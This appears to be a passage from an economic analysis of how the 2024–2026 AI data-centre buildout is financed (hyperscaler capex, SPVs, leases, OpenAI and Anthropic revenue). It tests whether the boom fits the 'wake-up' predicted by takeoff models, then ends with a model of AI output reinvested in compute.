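| Bio Anchors | None | At first, 10% to 50% of a large technology company's market value; later, a cap on the largest run of 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Full Takeoff Model | None | No separate limit; total spending on AI compute stops at 10% of world output |
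| AI 2027 | A separate trend that doesn't affect compute | None; chip production sets the pace |
| *AI in 2030* | A check on whether the projection is affordable | None, though a change in investor sentiment is a caveat |
| GATE | AI raises world output, which pays for more compute | The world as a whole can't borrow, so spending can't exceed its output |

None of the five models contains a company that can run out of money. In the Full Takeoff Model, for example, a budget of 5% of world output is equally secure whether customers or lenders fund it. GATE comes closest to including revenue, but its planner can take money from any part of the economy, so AI revenue never has to cover AI spending.

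### What the build-out costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, estimates how much money the United States would need for the AI buildout. A 1-gigawatt (GW) data center campus costs about $41 billion, of which roughly $28 billion goes to chips and other computing equipment, $11 billion to buildings, and $2 billion to power infrastructure.

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that builders will complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW later. Investment would total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about 3.6% of US GDP a year. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion presumably reflects rising costs and spending before 2033 on campuses that open later.

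The total is very uncertain because it includes plans that are not yet funded. According to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh included half of the reported capacity that had no completion date. An October version of the paper lowers the total to nearly $9 trillion for slightly more capacity, 188 GW by 2032, without explaining the change.

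Until 2026, the largest hyperscalers, which run the biggest cloud data centres, generated enough cash to cover their capital expenditure. Much of that cash came from advertising, shopping and ordinary software. In the equation, this money has the same effect as outside finance because it doesn't depend on AI sales. It is steadier than a loan, though, because managers can spend it without persuading a lender.

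Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a slightly lower estimate from Arete Research, which also projects a $600 billion gap as the companies commit more money to data centres.

The Chinese-language report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report earnings, three have negative free cash flow"; 王, 2026) gives the companies' third-quarter results. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure.

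| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | No comparable cloud business |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | 48% |

Together, the four spent $26 billion more than they brought in. Some of the differences have little to do with AI demand. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned, partly because suppliers delivered computing facilities late.

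### Who lends, and who bears the loss?

Hyperscalers are turning to outside investors as their spending outgrows their cash. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes this shift from cash flows to debt. The main financing arrangements differ in who loses money if demand is lower than expected.

| Arrangement | How it works | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | A hyperscaler borrows in its own name | Its shareholders, and the lenders if it can't repay |
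| Lease | A developer or property fund builds a data centre and rents it out | The tenant until the lease ends, then the owner |
| Joint venture | A hyperscaler and an investment fund own a project together, and the project borrows | The owners, then the project's lenders |
| Private credit | An investment fund lends directly to a company or project | The fund's investors |
| Special-purpose vehicle (SPV) | A separate company buys buildings or chips and borrows against the rent they will earn | The SPV's owners, then its lenders |
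| Securitisation | A lender packages claims on data-centre income and sells them | The investors who buy them |
| Vendor finance | A chipmaker lends to its customer or guarantees some of the customer's sales | The chipmaker |

One project can use several of these forms of financing at once. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta financed Hyperion, a 2 GW campus in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then raised $27 billion in debt through a chain of SPVs, against assets worth about $30 billion.

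Meta will be Hyperion's only tenant, on five consecutive four-year leases that run from 2029 to 2049. It wants short leases because its needs may change, while lenders want two decades of reliable income. To satisfy both, Meta provides a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves part of the campus when a lease ends, the venture puts that part up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if it sells for less than a guaranteed price. If the guarantee were $20 billion and the sale raised $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

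Meta will therefore have to either renew the lease or honour the guarantee, but current accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet. However, Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it more highly when it looks like a software company rather than a builder of infrastructure.

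The owners have much less money at stake than the lenders, since their equity covers only about 10% of the project's value. In *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, 许 reports Van Nieuwerburgh's warning that a 10% fall in cash flow could wipe out the equity in a project with this much debt, and that a larger fall would start to hurt lenders. Hyperion's projected income is 1.12 times its debt payments, according to EconoTimes, so an 11% shortfall would leave just enough to make them. Meta's guarantee protects the lenders from some of this risk, as long as Meta can pay.

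Chips make weaker collateral than buildings because they become obsolete faster. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up in June 2026 to raise $35 billion of debt. The SPV buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, so the debt stays off Anthropic's books. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV sells the chips. But Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying when demand for AI was weak, and used chips would probably sell for little then.

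Hyperscalers also bear some of the risk that AI companies will fail. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit ratings and could not have financed infrastructure on this scale alone. They rent capacity from hyperscalers, whose credit is good enough for landlords and lenders. If an AI company stops paying, the hyperscaler still owes its own rent.

Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion in lease commitments, including $660 billion off their balance sheets. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, call the off-balance-sheet vehicles "shadow borrowing", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). Banks often provide credit lines to these vehicles, so losses could reach the banking system. 许 puts the debt in such structures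 at about $1.4 trillion and reports that banks hold roughly half of it.

### How much could the markets supply?

Investors could provide far more than they have so far. Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers' additional computing needs to cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and outside capital to fund more than half of that. It expects about $800 billion to come from private credit, $200 billion from corporate debt and $150 billion from securitised and similar products.

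The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* adds up the possible sources of funding and finds about $7.5 trillion, only 14% more than a cost estimate of $6.6 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion projection exceeds the available funding, although it may cover a longer period.

If the $7.5 trillion became available over five years, it would supply $1.5 trillion a year, or a little over 1% of world output, far below the Full Takeoff Model's cap of 10%. Investors would probably offer more if AI could already do a fifth of all cognitive tasks. But spending could reach the cap only if they moved huge sums out of other investments or if AI's customers paid for most of it.

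### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is growing at a similar rate, but one company depends on investors much more than the other. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

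| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue growth since the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating result | −$10.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Operating result in the second quarter | −$10.1 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Revenue as a share of operating costs | 48% | 97% |

The comparison is rough because the companies have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's loss is also an adjusted figure (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic's profit margin was 15% on its own adjusted measure, which excludes pay in shares and some charitable charges.

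OpenAI's losses are growing in dollars but shrinking relative to its sales. It spent about $2.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $2.10 in the third. If it froze its costs, revenue would have to grow 2.1x to cover them, which would take about eight months at the past year's growth rate. But OpenAI plans to keep expanding, so it needs more outside funding. The first $11 billion of its latest round would cover about three months of losses.

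Sales growth may also have slowed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

Anthropic's operating loss came mainly from $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, according to its filing for an initial public offering, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

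Short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts, so Anthropic has committed to buying a lot of it in advance. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, the period Rijo gives, they come to about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Anthropic's customers have made no such promise. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text and other data its models process. Many customers could presumably cut their use quickly if a competitor became cheaper. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its IPO raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in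 Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums would cover about a quarter of the commitments. Future customers or investors will have to pay for the rest.

### How much revenue would break even?

Van Nieuwerburgh's costs make it possible to estimate what customers would have to pay. If investors require a return r and an asset lasts n years, the owner needs a constant yearly payment of

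cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Suppose investors require a 10% annual return, computing equipment lasts five years, and buildings and power infrastructure last twenty. A 1 GW campus then costs $7.4 billion a year for the equipment and $1.5 billion for the buildings and power infrastructure. Electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.6 billion, bringing the total to $9.5 billion a year.

Customers would have to pay about $1.7 trillion a year for all 183 GW if the equipment lasted five years, or $2.5 trillion if it lasted only three. Both figures cover only compute, so AI companies would need additional revenue for staff and profits. Even at the lower figure, the owners of American data centres alone would need more than half of the $3 trillion a year that AI could add at Davidson's wake-up threshold.

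The same method works for a single year's spending. A campus needs yearly revenue equal to about 23% of what it cost, so the roughly $1 trillion the world is spending on AI data centres in 2026 requires about $230 billion a year in extra revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, up from about $20 billion a year earlier. If all of that increase went to compute, it would cover a little over a third of the $230 billion. Other companies' AI sales would cover some of the rest, as would the extra advertising Meta sells with the help of AI.

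The result depends far more on future revenue growth than on the present gap. If the two companies' revenue kept growing 48% a quarter, it would reach about $520 billion a year by autumn 2027. If it stopped growing, as OpenAI's did in October and November, most of the new data centres would need other customers.

S&P Global Ratings forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will all have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, meaning that their operations won't generate enough cash to cover their capital expenditure, with no recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate from 2028 and that capital expenditure will grow more slowly. The recovery therefore depends partly on slower growth in spending. In a takeoff, where spending keeps growing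 fast, the companies would need outside finance for longer.

### Does revenue growth already justify the spending?

Optimists argue that customers want more compute than the cloud companies can supply. Activant Capital, an investment firm that would benefit if they are right, says new AI companies' annual recurring revenue rose from $5 billion to $47 billion in a year. It also cites cloud companies that describe themselves as "compute starved".

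The hyperscalers' results support part of this argument. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on $46 billion in revenue, and Google's had a profit margin of 36%. Microsoft has $677 billion of future sales under contract with commercial customers, 73% more than a year earlier. Data centres that are already running can evidently make money, although the reported profits depend on how long the companies assume their chips will last.

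Sceptics reply that some of this revenue comes from investors. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI company, which spends it all on cloud services, and the cloud company spends $8 billion of that on chips. The cloud company and the chipmaker report $18 billion in revenue between them, but no customer has bought any AI. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such links between chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers could spread a shock through the whole industry.

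Suppliers sometimes guarantee demand too. Chicago Booth describes a deal in which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy unsold data-centre capacity from CoreWeave, a cloud company that uses its chips, until early 2032. The $6.3 billion agreement makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow. But if customers disappear, Nvidia will have to pay for that capacity just when its own chip sales are probably falling.

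Circular deals are a much bigger concern for companies whose customers cover only part of their costs. Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, but at present it could pay nearly all its bills from sales. About half of what OpenAI spends comes from investors, so a cloud company that relies on OpenAI's contracts also relies indirectly on those investors. Anthropic's position could be weaker than it looks if many of its customers are start-ups spending investors' money, but whether they are can't be determined from its accounts.

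Revenue growth therefore justifies some of the spending but not yet all of it, and investors have started to distinguish between companies. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares fell after results that looked strong at first glance. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% in one day, their largest drop since the company went public. BIS researchers found that insurance against hyperscalers defaulting on their debt had become more expensive, especially when the hyperscaler had a lower credit rating.

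Investors who fund data centres may lose money on them and on their other holdings at the same time. Van Nieuwerburgh found that shares in data-centre landlords used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much. A fall in technology shares would therefore tend to hurt the landlords too, leaving many investors with less money to put into AI just as the companies needed more.

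## Was the investment boom of 2024 and 2025 the predicted wake-up?

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM), investment speeds up once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. The largest cloud companies began spending much faster in 2024, which looks like the wake-up he predicted a year earlier. But spending has grown faster than the model allows, and the acceleration began while AI was probably well short of the 6% threshold.

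### Spending since 2020

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals consistent with those Van Nieuwerburgh reports for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The last column of the table gives each year's growth as a continuous rate, the form Davidson uses.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the five companies | Change over the year | Continuous rate |
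|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | 30% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | 19% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | 45% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | 55% |
| 2026 (estimate) | $777 billion | +87% | 62% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | +42% | 35% |

The 2026 figure could turn out to be too low, since Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives the companies' own plans as of October: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together, these four plan to spend up to about $740 billion. His headline total of $828 billion also excludes Oracle but includes SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI.

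Other published totals cover different buyers. The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Dell'Oro Group includes all buyers but only their spending on data centres. It puts 2025 at $726 billion and expects 2026 to pass $1 trillion, as Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. Comparing the five companies' 2025 spending with TrendForce's figure for 2026 would suggest growth of 2.3x, when the five companies' own growth was 1.9x.

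None of the five companies reports how much of its capital expenditure is for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that cloud companies don't separate AI from ordinary cloud services in their revenue either. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, from the credit research firm CreditSights, attributes about 75% of 2026 spending to AI, which would be $580 billion of the $777 billion. A cruder method gives a similar answer. If non-AI spending had stayed at the 2023 total of $154 billion, AI's share would be 63% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. On that assumption, AI spending grew 2.4x in 2026, so the table understates how fast it is rising.

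The five companies' capital expenditure was about 0.1% of world output in 2020, 0.4% in 2025 and 0.6% in 2026. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that it was 0.6% of US GDP in 2023 and 1.4% in 2025, and that analysts expect 3.1% in 2027. The 2026 share of US GDP works out at about 2.5%.

Spending forecasts for 2027 cluster around $1.1 trillion. Goldman Sachs strategists expect $1.2 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's Arabic-language report *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) ("AI giants' spending set to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027"). After that, the analysts in Vanguard's series expect spending to stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year to 2030.

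Analysts' past forecasts give little reason to trust the plateau they predict. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that analysts have raised their 2027 forecasts for the five companies by an average of 183%, against a usual revision of 33%. The forecast for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Dell'Oro had expected data-centre spending to reach $1 trillion only in 2029. FactSet (2026) called 2026 the peak year for growth, but noted that the expected peak keeps moving later.

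These revisions count against GATE's assumption of perfect foresight, at least for analysts, because people who had foreseen the returns would have had little to revise. They fit the FTM's assumption that investors learn about the returns along the way, though in the FTM they learn everything at once.

### The pace

From 2020 to 2025, the five companies' spending grew at a continuous rate of 29% a year, a little above the 22% that Davidson expected after wake-up. But it grew 15% a year from 2020 to 2023 and 54% a year from 2023 to 2026, and the second rate is well above his range of 10% to 40%. If spending had grown 22% a year from 2023, it would have reached $298 billion in 2026. The estimate for 2026 is 2.6 times that.

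The increase fits the model better in shape than in size. In the FTM, wake-up changes the growth rate of spending but not its starting level. Epoch AI fitted a single growth rate to the five companies' quarterly spending, including new finance leases, from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, and got 72% a year (90% confidence interval 66% to 78%), or 54% if compounded continuously. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extrapolated this trend to $770 billion for 2026 and noted that companies and analysts expected less. By the autumn, the companies' planned spending had reached that figure.

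Davidson's 22% was an estimate of how fast factories could expand, and he ignored changes in chip prices. Higher prices absorb some of the spending. Amazon blamed memory costs when it raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. But prices can't explain the growth in 2025, when yearly additions to the world's AI compute grew 2.7x. If chips improved 1.35x that year, the rate Dean used for AI 2027, buyers installed twice as many chips as in 2024, which is a continuous growth rate of 69%.

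More likely, AI chips took over production capacity from other products. Davidson left this out of his estimate because it can't go on indefinitely. It fits a finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025. Once little capacity remains to take over, growth has to come from new factories, and 22% may be about right for that phase.

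In the FTM, the largest training run's share of the world's compute also grows after wake-up, at 72% a year. The actual rate is between 55% and 78%, given that training runs are growing 4x to 5x a year and installed capacity 2.3x. But this match isn't evidence of a wake-up, because training compute has been growing about 5x a year since 2020, and the boom in capital expenditure began in 2024.

### The trigger

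Davidson estimated that AI would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output once it had automated 1% of cognitive tasks. Estimates of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which by that measure corresponds to automating at most 0.2% of cognitive tasks.

The same reasoning still gives less than 1% for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Their revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $108 billion, or 0.2% on Davidson's scale. Other companies' AI sales would raise the figure, and customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. But for these two companies' products to reach the 6% threshold, which is $3 trillion a year, customers would have to gain about $28 for every dollar they spend.

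Sales are a poor test of the trigger, though, because the trigger depends on what AI could do if organisations made adoption a priority. Davidson warned that this would be hard to measure, but time savings offer a rough estimate. According to Fortune (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) acknowledges in its 2026 annual report that studies of individual tasks consistently find time savings of 20% to 50%. At a 50% saving, the tasks AI helps with would have to make up 12% of all cognitive work for the overall saving to equal 6%. At a 20% saving, they would have to make up 30%.

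Programming, writing, analysis and customer service could plausibly add up to that much, so 2026 models may well be able to do 6% of cognitive work. The estimate is biased upward because researchers tend to study tasks that suit AI, and downward because the models they test are out of date by the time the results appear.

To meet the "could readily automate" condition, AI must be able to do the work, and there must be enough computing capacity to run a copy of it for every worker it would replace. Davidson thought the computing requirement would rarely matter, but it might in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

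Even if AI has now crossed the threshold, the boom began at least two years earlier. The model's compute scale shows how early the boom was. The largest training run known in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 operations. If training compute has grown 5x a year since then and algorithms have improved 2.5x a year since 2020, which is Korinek's estimate, the largest run in mid-2024 used about 10^27.5 operations of effective compute. Davidson's best guess for wake-up is 10^30.7, more than a thousand times as much, and the largest run wouldn't reach it until mid-2027. With Davidson's own slower estimate of algorithmic progress, it would take until the end of 2029.

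Perhaps his best guess was too high. He also ran the model with a median of 10^31 operations for full automation instead of 10^36. Combined with a gap of 3 orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% of tasks, this puts wake-up at 10^27, which the largest run would have passed in early 2024, just as spending took off. But the same settings imply that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks by the end of 2024. Firms willing to spend a year reorganising could then have automated work worth $10 trillion a year, yet OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning only about $20 billion a year in the autumn of 2025. Investors probably moved before the threshold.

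Davidson's reasoning leaves room for that, since he expected impressive demonstrations to attract investment before AI earned much. GPT-4 was such a demonstration, and Epoch AI's trend starts in the quarter after OpenAI released it. Investors who extrapolate from a demonstration respond to what they expect AI to do later. The FTM can't represent them because its trigger for faster spending growth depends on what AI can do now. Anyone who runs the model with today's observed spending growth and keeps the 6% trigger therefore risks counting the same change in investors' expectations twice.

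### Research and other industries

A full wake-up would also speed up research on chips and algorithms. In the FTM, growth in hardware research rises from about 4% a year to 17%. If that had happened at the end of 2023, the world's chip research budget would be about 1.5 times its old trend by the end of 2026. A change that big should be visible in the accounts of chip designers, chip manufacturers and their equipment suppliers.

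Capital expenditure by cloud companies is almost no evidence of a wake-up in chip research spending, because that money buys finished chips and buildings. Some of it reaches chip research indirectly, through the profits of companies such as Nvidia. But Nvidia's research spending was already growing 19% a year from 2016 to 2021, so fast growth there wouldn't be enough to show a wake-up. Research spending would have to speed up across the whole industry.

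The test is close to useless for software research. The model raises growth in research inputs from 20% to 25% a year, which makes them only 16% larger after three years than they would have been at 20%. Nobody measures the world's AI researchers accurately enough to detect that difference. AI companies' budgets for experiments have grown much faster than 25% a year, but the FTM's figure refers to people, and the model treats computing power for experiments as a separate input.

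Suppliers have responded more clearly in the parts of chipmaking that held AI back. They planned for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to grow about 1.6x a year, which is a continuous rate of 47%. But these specialised steps had been small, so their growth doesn't imply that the construction of chip factories sped up as much.

There is little sign of a wake-up outside technology. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the five companies' share of all capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028. Together with the spending totals, these shares imply that investment by the other S&P 500 companies grew only about 8% a year from 2020 to 2025, against 29% for the five. Epoch AI estimates that the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five also rose, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end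 of 2025.

### An early wake-up

People who have studied the boom explain it in three main ways. The first is that investors woke up sooner than the 6% trigger implies. The investor dcahn comes close to this view in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, though he considers the spending a mistake. He argued in 2025 that the probability of artificial general intelligence implied by spending on data centres was rising, while the probability implied by researchers' reasoning was falling.

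Revenue growth in 2026 has weakened his case that investment was rising despite the evidence. He also reads too much into the spending. Wachter and Wachter found that the five companies' investment implies a gain of about 5% of US GDP, or roughly $1.4 trillion a year, which is about half of what AI could add worldwide at Davidson's threshold. Companies could spend this much without expecting general intelligence, as long as they expect AI to become about as useful as the FTM's investors require before they act.

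The companies' public explanations are more modest still. In April, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, attributed the company's spending plans to "unprecedented internal and external demand" for AI compute (Fortune, 2026). Google Cloud's revenue had grown 63% in a year, and customers had signed contracts for a further $462 billion. Alphabet was responding to orders rather than to AI's abilities or its distant returns. But executives have good reason to give shareholders the most cautious explanation available.

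### A partial wake-up

Potlogea and Ho take GATE's $25 trillion figure as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. If so, investors have recognized only part of AI's value, though the gap between the planner's budget and actual budgets has narrowed since 2024.

The exact size of the gap depends on a model whose growth forecasts its own makers reject. The unevenness of the boom is better evidence of a partial wake-up. Five companies have increased their investment fivefold in three years. Most large American companies have changed theirs much less, and bond buyers aren't demanding the interest rates that explosive growth would bring. The FTM can't represent this difference because it models the wake-up as a single switch.

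This description does not imply that anyone should spend more, because the five companies may be mistaken about AI and the savers and manufacturers who hold back may be right.

### An ordinary boom driven by rivalry

In *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, Rungcharoenkitkul models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. A company that invests more improves its chance of winning, but only by lowering its rivals' chances. Each company ignores the loss it causes the others, so together they build too much. Committing early also has strategic value, which pushes companies towards debt and circular deals. The paper groups this overbuilding with earlier booms and busts, including those in canals and railways in the 19th century and dotcom companies in the 1990s.

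Other industry observers describe the same motive. Baron Fung of Dell'Oro told Network World that "there's an investment race happening". *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, because a company that stopped investing might lose business customers and its partnerships with AI developers.

Investment in the BIS model is around 50% above the socially efficient level, according to PwC Plus' *BIS Working Papers No 1367*. That excess is a large waste of money, but it is much too small to explain the boom. Suppose rivalry had no effect in 2023 and inflated spending by 50% in 2026. Without rivalry, the five companies would have spent $518 billion in 2026, still 3.4 times as much as in 2023. Their spending would have grown 40% a year, at the top of Davidson's range. Rivalry on this scale would account for about two fifths of the increase.

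Earlier booms show that a technology can attract this much capital without being transformative in the takeoff sense. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that American railway investment averaged 2.4% of GDP for 25 years, about what the five companies will spend in 2026. Highways averaged 1.6%, electrification 1.1% and telecoms 0.8%. Slok finds the speed of the current boom more unusual than its size. He expects spending on data centres to rise by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year from 2025 to 2027. Housing investment rose by 0.5 points a year in its fastest phase before 2005, and telecoms investment by about 0.15 points a year in the late 1990s.

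A race and a wake-up can also happen together. Companies compete harder for a market when they expect it to be larger, so rivalry can amplify a change in expectations without having caused it. That combination fits the record best. A few companies raised their expectations early, and competition then pushed their spending above what those expectations alone would justify, which explains both why growth exceeded 22% and why it has stayed so concentrated.

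### Evidence that could separate the three

Spending after 2027 will help show which explanation is right, because they predict different paths. If spending grew 22% a year from $1.1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $2.1 trillion in 2030, but analysts expect $1.2 trillion. S&P Global divides ordinary investment cycles into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. Spending falls when the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance. Financing will matter more than it did in the first years of the boom, since Epoch AI found that the companies' capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%.

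Growth alone wouldn't settle the matter, because an ordinary boom can also last a long time. A more revealing case would be one in which revenue disappoints while AI keeps improving. Investors in the FTM would carry on, since their behaviour depends only on what AI can do. Companies in an ordinary cycle would cut back. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a condition for when revenue is high enough:

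AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure / useful life + operating costs + cost of capital × capital invested

The first term on the right covers wear on only one year's purchases, so it is too low for a company that also bought equipment in earlier years. Annual wear should instead be the whole stock divided by its useful life. Using the crude split above, the five companies have put about $970 billion into AI since the start of 2024. If what they bought lasts five years and investors require 10%, the companies need $194 billion a year for wear and $97 billion for investors, or about $290 billion before operating costs. Goldman Sachs puts the break-even point at a similar $300 billion. If revenue stayed below that for a few years and the companies kept expanding anyway, they would have to be either racing one another or looking well beyond current sales.

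A large company's withdrawal could help distinguish those two motives. If companies are investing to beat their rivals, those that remain have less reason to build once one drops out. If they expect high returns whatever their rivals do, they should buy the chips and power that the departing company no longer wants. The test works only if the company leaves for reasons of its own, such as trouble with its lenders. If it leaves because it has learned something bad about AI, the others will probably learn it too and cut their spending, whichever motive they had.

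If a partial wake-up were becoming a full one, research budgets would grow faster across the chip industry, companies outside technology would start to invest more, and long-term real interest rates would rise further on good news about AI. So far, however, bond yields have tended to fall when companies release important new models.

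## What happens when AI's output is reinvested in compute?

The money behind the boom has come partly from older businesses and from lenders. If AI could do most human work, its own output could pay for the expansion instead. AI would add to what the world produces, people would spend part of the extra output on more AI, and the new AI would add to output again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe this loop with an equation that, before wear and tear, amounts to:

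new AI workers per year = saving rate × fraction of saving put into AI × output / cost of one AI worker

An AI worker here means enough computing power to do one person's job. Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year, saves 25% of it, and puts a fifth of that saving into AI. That $6 trillion a year would buy 100 million AI workers at $60,000 each, about 3% of a world workforce of 3.5 billion. At $6,000 each, it would buy 1 billion.

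The loop can sustain itself only if AI workers produce enough to replace themselves as they wear out. Human workers earn $50 trillion a year worldwide, or $14,000 each. If computing equipment loses 30% of its value a year, as GATE assumes, a $60,000 AI worker costs $18,000 a year to maintain, more than the average person earns. A $6,000 AI worker costs $1,800 a year, so if it produces as much as the average person earns, its owners can maintain it by reinvesting 13% of its output. The $60,000 AI worker could still pay for itself in a highly paid job, and companies would presumably use it there first.

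### When savers can buy labour

Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard formula for output:

output = productivity × labour^0.7 × capital^0.3

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because the same number of people have to run twice as many machines. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Investment can't increase the number of people, so each extra machine adds less than the last. Once investors can buy AI workers, they can increase capital and labour together, and investment no longer has these diminishing returns.

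The economy then settles at a constant growth rate that depends on the saving rate and the cost of AI workers. In this model, savers get the fastest growth by putting 70% of their investment into AI workers and 30% into other capital. With American data for 2019, that gives

growth rate = 1,262 × saving rate / (cost of one AI worker)^0.7 − wear

The table shows what this implies at a saving rate of 25%. The last column assumes all equipment loses 30% of its value a year, which is reasonable for chips but high for buildings.

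| Cost of one AI worker | AI workers that $6 trillion buys | Yearly growth before wear | Yearly growth after wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 100 million | 14% | −16% |
| $15,000 | 400 million | 38% | 8% |
| $6,000 | 1 billion | 71% | 41% |

The negative figure means an economy run entirely by AI workers would shrink. With humans still working, output wouldn't fall, but the loop would add little.

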